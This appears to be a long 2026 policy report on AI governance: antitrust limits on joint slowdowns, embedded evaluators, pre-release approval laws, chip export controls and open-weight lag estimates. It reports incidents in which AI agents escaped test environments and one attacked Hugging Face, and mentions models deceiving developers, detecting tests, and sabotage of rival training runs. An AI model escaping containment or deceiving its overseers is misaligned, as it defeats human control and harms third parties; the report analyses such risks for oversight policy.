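Within nine hours the heads of the other leading laboratories had backed Dario Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right", and that Altman and Hassabis also agreed with the direction. Altman had gone a little further the day before. When asked why he did not meet the others and make a plan, he replied, "I think that will happen". But *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that nobody had explained whether the companies would stop certain work or only slow it down, or who would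 monitor them.

Suleyman joined in on 14 September, the day Microsoft published its draft code. He defined coordination as "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*), but declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any pact. He said laboratories had discussed embedded evaluators for years, and he named four obstacles. Companies would have to find a neutral third party, define what the evaluators would do, decide when they would start, and settle the details with regulators.

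These difficulties are real, but a single company can get past most of them by choosing an evaluator and signing a contract. Suleyman's request was also weaker than Amodei's plan. The disclosure he asked for would let outsiders find out that a model was dangerous, but it would not require any company to wait.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American competition law makes it harder for AI companies to restrain themselves together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement regardless of the reasons for them. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are among these, and a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

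He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and others pause similar work. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If they sign a formal pact, the risk is high. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, fall in between. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

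Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

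Nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The case gives every company a reason to be careful about the next joint announcement, even though public statements of agreement do not prove a conspiracy.

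AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an expert survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found in November that most respondents opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One respondent noted that industries have a long history of agreeing on anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

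Antitrust law still leaves the companies considerable room to act on safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they can already do more joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Antitrust law is a good reason not to sign a joint limit on the pace of development, but it does little to justify a company's refusal to accept inspections or delay its own model. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring every developer to stop at a specified threshold, because complying with it would not count as conspiracy.

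### What they had agreed by December

The main result was an accord that Trump and the heads of several companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Each company promised to set up robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories, but nobody from Microsoft.

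The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. Under the accord, an external auditor checks a company's controls, which is more than most companies had before. But the company designs those controls, and the accord neither limits the pace of development nor specifies a result that would keep a model off the market. Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* that Altman called the accord "much better than nothing". Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

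The signatories also disagree about how much risk to accept. Altman wants the world to accept some hacking and fraud in return for AI's benefits, but not catastrophe. Amodei favours a regulator that could block or reverse a release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). The two positions are compatible in principle, but a pact would require both companies to apply the same definition of "catastrophic" to the same test results.

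The pact Altman hinted at does not appear to have been announced by early December. In November, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, an agreement with governments, but according to The Next Web it contains no common risk limits. After jointly endorsing a slower pace, the companies mostly slowed down separately, each choosing by how much.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step has made the most progress. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR had received access similar to its own staff's. Amodei's plan had promised such teams desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR team's reports but cannot veto them, although it could have vetoed METR's earlier review of its risk report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

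OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access addresses a weakness that the summer's break-ins exposed. An evaluator who receives only a finished model cannot see that agents escaped during an earlier test or that managers ignored an alert, but an evaluator with a company badge and laptop might.

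Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only tell people what it found, so limits on publishing matter a great deal. Redactions can leave readers with a conclusion they can't check, as happened when METR judged Anthropic's monitoring partly on examples missing from the public version. A delay could be worse, because if OpenAI asked an evaluator to hold back a critical report for two months and released the model in the meantime, customers would receive the model before the evaluator could publish the problem it had found.

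METR now works inside both companies, which partly provides the mutual inspection needed in the payoff example. It could notice if one company was racing ahead while the other waited. But it might not be able to tell the other company, because its contracts protect confidential information and passing on a competitor's plans could create the antitrust problem that Felstead describes. The two companies also have no agreed pace for METR to check. And if both come to depend on the same few evaluators, one evaluator's blind spot will affect both.

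### Does containment talk protect the incumbents?

Critics suspect that established companies warn about dangerous AI because strict rules would keep out newcomers. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to turn regulation to their advantage. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

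Fixed safety costs weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. If a safety assessment cost $10 million per model, it would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Suleyman has admitted that restrictions on open-weight models would have benefited Inflection.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration had spent the summer developing a framework for frontier models that it did not plan to publish. According to a source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, and smaller and open-source developers worried about the consequences. Small companies can't prepare for a threshold if they aren't allowed to see it. This shows that large companies have better access to government while rules are being shaped, but not that they invented the danger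 to get that access.

Amodei says it depends on the rule. He wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, including itself (Fortune (2026)). His best example is SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish their safety rules. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei says Anthropic supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. That support makes it unlikely that Anthropic only wanted to burden start-ups.

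Ferguson's objection is weaker than it sounds. If a company wants to wait but fears its competitors, either a law that binds everyone or permission to make an agreement would help, so it makes sense to ask for both. A voluntary slowdown by the leaders would also help smaller competitors catch up, so it would protect the leaders only if they could impose it on everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have since partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying training or releases at their own expense, though both also stood to improve their reputations before selling shares to the public.

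The other version of the charge, that containment is a way of selling trust, fits Microsoft better. Albergotti believes Suleyman's concern about safety is genuine, since he was raising it long before ChatGPT. But companies now have to pay people to customise AI, build guardrails around it and monitor it. Microsoft wants to sell AI that automates complicated work in Office and Windows without this extra labour, which it can do only if the AI reliably stays within its limits.

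This commercial interest helps somewhat, because customers will pay for protection against failures that hurt them. A bank will reward a supplier whose agents never send money to the wrong account. It has much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from an accident during internal testing or from an engineered pandemic, so the commercial incentive is weakest for the risks that Suleyman considers most serious.

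Exempting small companies is also risky, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer with few customers could still publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. A rule based on what a model can do would cover that developer, but would bring back the testing costs that hurt start-ups. Governments could pay for the tests, as Suleyman suggested in his ten steps.

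## Does any law require proof of containment before release?

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a law of this kind. He proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models, specific tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

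Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI*, in which it supported licences for highly capable models and asked governments to require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water supplies or city traffic. Microsoft compared these with the emergency brakes in lifts and trains. Developers would have to give people a way to slow or stop the system, and operators would have to test the brakes regularly. The system would run only in licensed data centres, which could provide a second brake if the first failed.

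The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The developer must provide a stop button or an equivalent that lets a person halt the system in a safe state. The developer must confirm that the system meets this requirement before selling it, but usually does the check itself. The EU has postponed the requirement until December 2027.

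In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An inspector could test such a switch in advance by having the company use it on a running copy of the model.

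Microsoft's emphasis seems to have changed. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) mentions neither licences nor safety brakes. It argues that organisations must be able to see what their AI systems are doing and intervene when necessary, "not just assess them before deployment".

Safety brakes on infrastructure would do little against the imaginary hacking model, which can cause damage without being connected to a power station. For general-purpose models like that one, how close a law comes to the release condition depends on what the developer must show, to whom, and by what point, and on whether the authority can refuse.

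### Europe can refuse a model after its release

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance with the Act another way. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

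Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories have to divide the risk into measurable levels based on what a model can do. They may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they find the risk acceptable.

On paper this is stricter than Microsoft's published framework, which has no levels for loss of control. The code allows companies to publish only a summary, so Microsoft may have described such levels to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, without making them public.

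A company that wants to sell the hacking model in Europe must send the AI Office a report by the day of release, with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In some cases the full report may arrive up to 15 working days later. The company can release the model without waiting for a reply. If the AI Office disagreed with the report, the Commission could demand more information, test the model itself and require better safeguards. As a last resort, it could restrict the model or have it withdrawn. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, along with the power to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

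The Commission can refuse a model, but normally only after customers have it. The developer sets the level of acceptable risk, although the Commission can dispute that level.

### Does the AI Act cover an escape during a test?

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It then turned to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to developers, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds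 second regular meeting* adds that both companies had to report every instance in which a model "breached containment" and what they had changed as a result.

By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open that month or slip to January. The Commission officially confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

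The EU AI Act may not apply to the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not police the testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

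Two passages in the Act give the Commission some support. Under the weaker one, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The stronger one requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks that stem from development, as well as those from sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything that happened during development were exempt.

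Scannell's side can answer that companies have this duty for the models they put on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission should have an easier case if the company already sold the escaped model in Europe. Stanciuc's account suggests the Commission may argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. That argument would not require treating the escape itself as a release.

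If the Commission loses, a developer could let a model escape during a test and damage other companies without breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Other laws would still apply. For example, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI says the suit has no merit. But such laws deal with harm that has already happened and do not require anyone to test a laboratory's isolation beforehand.

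### California and New York removed the bans on release

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. The report summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

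The law sets no limit on acceptable risk and gives no official the power to block a release. A developer that violates its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. The law addresses internal use of models better, because developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

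The law's incident-reporting rules have a large gap. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came much closer to the release condition. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules, although Altman had asked for licences a year earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state should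 not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but rejected the bill's approach.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in 2025, as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to drop the ban. The remaining law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, but they will not need its approval to release a model.

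### What Congress is considering

No federal law requires approval either. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Yet later that month the government had Anthropic's Fable 5 taken off the market. The Office of Rep. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to do it.

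Signatories of the White House accord of September are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set standards for their internal controls in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). But an auditor who finds a company's controls inadequate will not be able to stop a release.

Several proposals would give the government that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most developed, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table also includes a proposed ban on superintelligence and a draft that Anthropic circulated.

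| Proposal | What the developer must show, and who checks | Must it wait for approval? | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations assess the model | Yes, before release | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent organisations assess the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
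| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company test the model against government standards | Testing comes before internal or external deployment | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | No evidence would make superintelligence legal | Approval is not available | The ban is permanent |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who need no licence, assess the model | No | Only if it shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

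The MONITOR Act comes closest in form to requiring proof of containment before release, since it would keep a model off the market until somebody approves it. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act would at least give companies a procedure to follow, which the Fable 5 order did not.

The broader SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test models before the company's own staff use them, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Even this bill might not have prevented the summer's break-ins without rules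 for the tests themselves.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months.

Suleyman wants developers to carry the burden of proof, but Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove danger in court and let the developer release its model without proving anything. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic had reason to want a court involved after the Fable 5 order. But judges could review an order after it takes effect, which would protect companies from arbitrary decisions without leaving a dangerous model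 on sale during the hearing.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said in October that this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web.

Sanders and Casar's bill would create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban on superintelligence needs some way to recognise it, but no general test can do that for every program. The bill partly avoids this problem by also outlawing systems with listed "precursor" traits, which officials could look for directly. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that this would criminalise AI that people already use. Traits such as autonomy come in degrees, so the ban's effect would depend on the threshold officials set.

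The FRONTIER Act has changed quickly since July, when its sponsors wanted it to replace state laws on catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI rules, objected that the bill let developers decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model. It also warned that the planned market for outside safety assessments would take years to set up, while the ban on state laws would start at once. The revised bill lets the government block a model and leaves stronger state laws in place, but its original Republican co-sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, has not formally backed it.

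The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. The Senate is negotiating separately, and a draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed the override but weakened the power to block, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

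### Should developers need approval before release?

Approval matters most when a release can't be undone. Europe's power to withdraw a model works reasonably well if the developer runs it on its own servers. If the developer publishes the weights, people may have made thousands of copies before the AI Office reviews the report, so a regulator has to decide about such a model before its release.

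A law would also remove much of the penalty for being careful, because competitors would have to wait too. Schiff (2026) makes this point about independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wants the law to require them at every company instead of relying on companies to volunteer. In September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding standards and for independent evaluation before internal and external deployment. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they argue that voluntary audits cover only what the companies allow.

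The main objection is that nobody has agreed on a test. California's law and the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) both define catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Neither definition specifies which laboratory result would show that a model might cause such a catastrophe. Microsoft writes that nobody can meaningfully assess progress "if every organization measures AI risks differently". The AI Office is still asking experts how to evaluate models from inside a company, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

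China shows that approval before release can work when a test exists. Companies there must register a chatbot with the authorities before public release, and an official standard from 2024 requires it to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer. But those questions mostly concern forbidden content, which an examiner can recognise on sight. A containment test has to show that a model won't escape in circumstances nobody has thought of, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

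Companies that release models without approval have no better test than a regulator would, so the lack of one is less of an argument against requiring approval. Either way, someone has to decide under uncertainty. The developer has more information, but it also stands to gain sales, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in its decision. Regulators are biased toward caution, because they get blamed for a disaster they allowed but rarely for delaying a useful product.

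While officials examine the hacking model, hospitals can't use it to find security flaws in their own systems, and attackers may already have something similar. Regulators are also short of staff. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. If a review takes three months and a developer improves its model every two, the company will have replaced each version before officials finish reviewing it. They could approve small updates automatically and review only large gains in capability, but they would need a reliable way to measure those gains.

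Approval may also favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. The July FRONTIER Act applied only to developers that spend substantial amounts on AI research, and one of its supporters said this would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Obernolte). Spending is a better guide to danger than revenue, since the most capable models cost a lot to train. A spending threshold would still exempt a small company that cheaply retrained somebody else's open-weight model for hacking.

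Bills that rely on private verification organisations have another weakness if developers can choose and pay their own verifier, because a strict verifier will lose customers to a lenient one. The regulator could prevent this by assigning a verifier to each developer and charging all developers a fee to cover the cost.

A regulator could begin with conditions that inspectors already know how to check. It could refuse a licence to any developer that lacks a working off switch, adequate protection for its model weights, or monitoring that alerts a person immediately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs simply because they trust institutions. These checks would catch developers who had neglected the basics, but they would not prove that a model can be contained.

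Before the summer's tests began, an inspector could have found Anthropic's mistake within minutes by checking whether its test machines could reach the internet. The inspector would probably still have passed OpenAI's test environment, because nobody yet knew about the flaws that let its agents escape.

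## Can containment hold across borders?

Even the strictest national licensing law would leave hospitals exposed to a hacking model published by a developer abroad. Industry figures broadly agree about this danger and have proposed several international arrangements to address it, but they disagree about who should have the power to enforce a limit.

### From a scientific panel to sabotage

In August 2023 Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer set out a plan for governing AI worldwide. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, argued that the rules have to be watertight, because a single dangerous model from the worst-governed country could do damage everywhere. They proposed three arrangements:

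- A scientific panel would establish what AI can do and what risks it poses. It would limit nothing.
- The United States and China would agree on limits for advanced chips and data centres, and a third party would police them.
- A Geotechnology Stability Board would prevent and respond to crises, much as the Financial Stability Board does for the world's banks. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

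Making the board effective would be hard. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over banks and relies on its member governments to act, so an AI board would probably depend on the US and Chinese governments. The board would also have to act very quickly. Meta's Llama 1 leaked online in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced it. A board could have made a website delete the file, but it could not have deleted the copies people had already saved.

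Two months later Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked only for the panel. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gathers climate research without doing its own. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Schmidt and Suleyman (2023) wanted the AI panel to stay out of policy as well, so that governments would trust its findings. Companies would be expected to report to it before any law required them to. Eight days later Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published design principles for the panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Amodei and Bremmer were among the signatories.

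The panel has come closer to happening than the other ideas. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI whose reports can inform policy but not prescribe it. Such a panel can help with containment, since governments that disagree about what a model can do are unlikely to agree on what to forbid. But the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each full assessment, which would be too slow for AI, where a model may lead the field for only a few months.

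In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) returned to his book's broader programme of treaties, audits, licences and a mass movement. He wanted humanity to remain able to refuse a technology in the extreme case. He did not say who would enforce the treaties.

In March 2025 Schmidt turned to a much harsher kind of enforcement in a paper with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can already deter each other by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, or seemed likely to lose control of it, its rivals would disable the project.

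The rivals would start by spying on the developer. Then they might use insiders to tamper with the training data, so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre itself.

MAIM's main attraction is that it needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. But MAIM's threat of sabotage also depends on states knowing what a rival is doing and recognising when a project has become intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting that threshold among the "wicked" problems. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. A foreign government could take this as the start of the runaway progress that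 MAIM is meant to prevent, or as one company's forecast about its future models. Covert tampering is also risky, because a model with corrupted training may behave in ways its makers don't expect.

Deterrence works poorly against terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues would instead deny them the means to attack. Governments would track advanced chips, and companies would secure their models' weights well enough to prevent theft by terrorists, though not by a superpower. Companies would also check customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous abilities. States would agree to prohibit the open release of any model as skilled as an expert virologist. This is one of the more concrete release conditions proposed in the industry because it specifies which ability would rule out releasing a model's weights. The condition still requires a test for that ability and someone to administer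 it.

### Chips as a choke point

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Officials can count chips, track them and stop them at a border, all of which are hard to do with ideas or files. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

They also want to build some enforcement into the chips. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from several known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. A chip could also require regular permission from its supplier and stop working without it.

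Knowing a chip's location does not stop a customer in Beijing from renting one that is legally in Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that American export controls have, since November 2023, required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China. But Chinese developers could still rent computing power in data centres owned by other companies.

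The US rule of 19 November 2026 is an attempt to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to

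12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is low, since developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips. If each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second and training uses 40 per cent of that speed, the 760 chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ calculations, the amount above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The rule adds together data centres that function as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work across them. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

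The United States has tightened its control of rented chips but loosened other controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The November rule also formally removed the Biden administration's control on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

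### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The Business Times attributed this to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The estimate suggests that chips matter a great deal, but it is a forecast, and Moonshot would benefit if American officials thought the rule too harsh. The rule is also too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

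Earlier controls, which left the rental route open, did not keep Chinese developers far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So a Chinese company with restricted access to chips was ahead of Amazon, which faced no such restriction, at least among developers who publish their weights.

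Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months in September and cited Epoch AI's estimate of four months. The difference from Raschka's figure may come from the method, so it is weak evidence that the gap is closing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of tests for all models, because every test reflects the time when it was made.

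None of these figures shows what would have happened without controls. Chinese developers might have caught up with American ones if they could have bought chips freely. Chip controls also do not prevent them from learning from closed models through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers somewhat, but have not put them years behind.

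### How long does holding back a model keep its abilities scarce?

In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman expected open versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals. If the lag is three months, a developer that holds back a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gains much less time.

Let L be the number of months that open-weight developers need to match a closed model after its release, and H the number of months by which its developer delays that release. Let s be the share of the delay that also holds up the open-weight developers. If they would reach the same ability without ever seeing the model, s is 0. If they cannot start catching up until it is public, perhaps because they rely on distillation, s is 1. Counting from the day the developer could have released its model, an equivalent that anyone can download arrives after

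L + s × H months

L is about 3 for general ability, by Raschka's figure. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates a lag of six to seven months. The table uses the middle of that range and a delay of two months, roughly the time between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the general launch of Fable 5.

| | Open-weight developers don't need to see the model (s = 0) | They have to see it first (s = 1) |
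|---|---|---|
| General ability (L = 3) | 3 months | 5 months |
| Hacking (L = 6.5) | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |

If s is 0, the delay does not postpone the downloadable version. It only keeps people from using the developer's own version in the meantime. Once L months have passed, attackers have an equivalent, and withholding the model mostly deprives honest users.

The calculation assumes that the lag stays constant, that test scores reflect the dangerous ability, that nobody steals the weights, and that no other company releases a similar model first. The last assumption is especially doubtful because by August 2026, about four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra.

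An exceptional model could keep its lead for longer. In June Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If open-weight developers follow the trend with their usual lag, they would need 13 to 14 months to match Mythos, until May or June 2027. If Mythos had been on trend, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026.

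Chip controls might also lengthen the lag. Suppose Moonshot went from a major release every six months to one every twelve, and each new model was three months behind at release. Just before the next release, Moonshot would be 15 months behind instead of 9. But another open-weight developer could shorten the overall lag by releasing a model in between.

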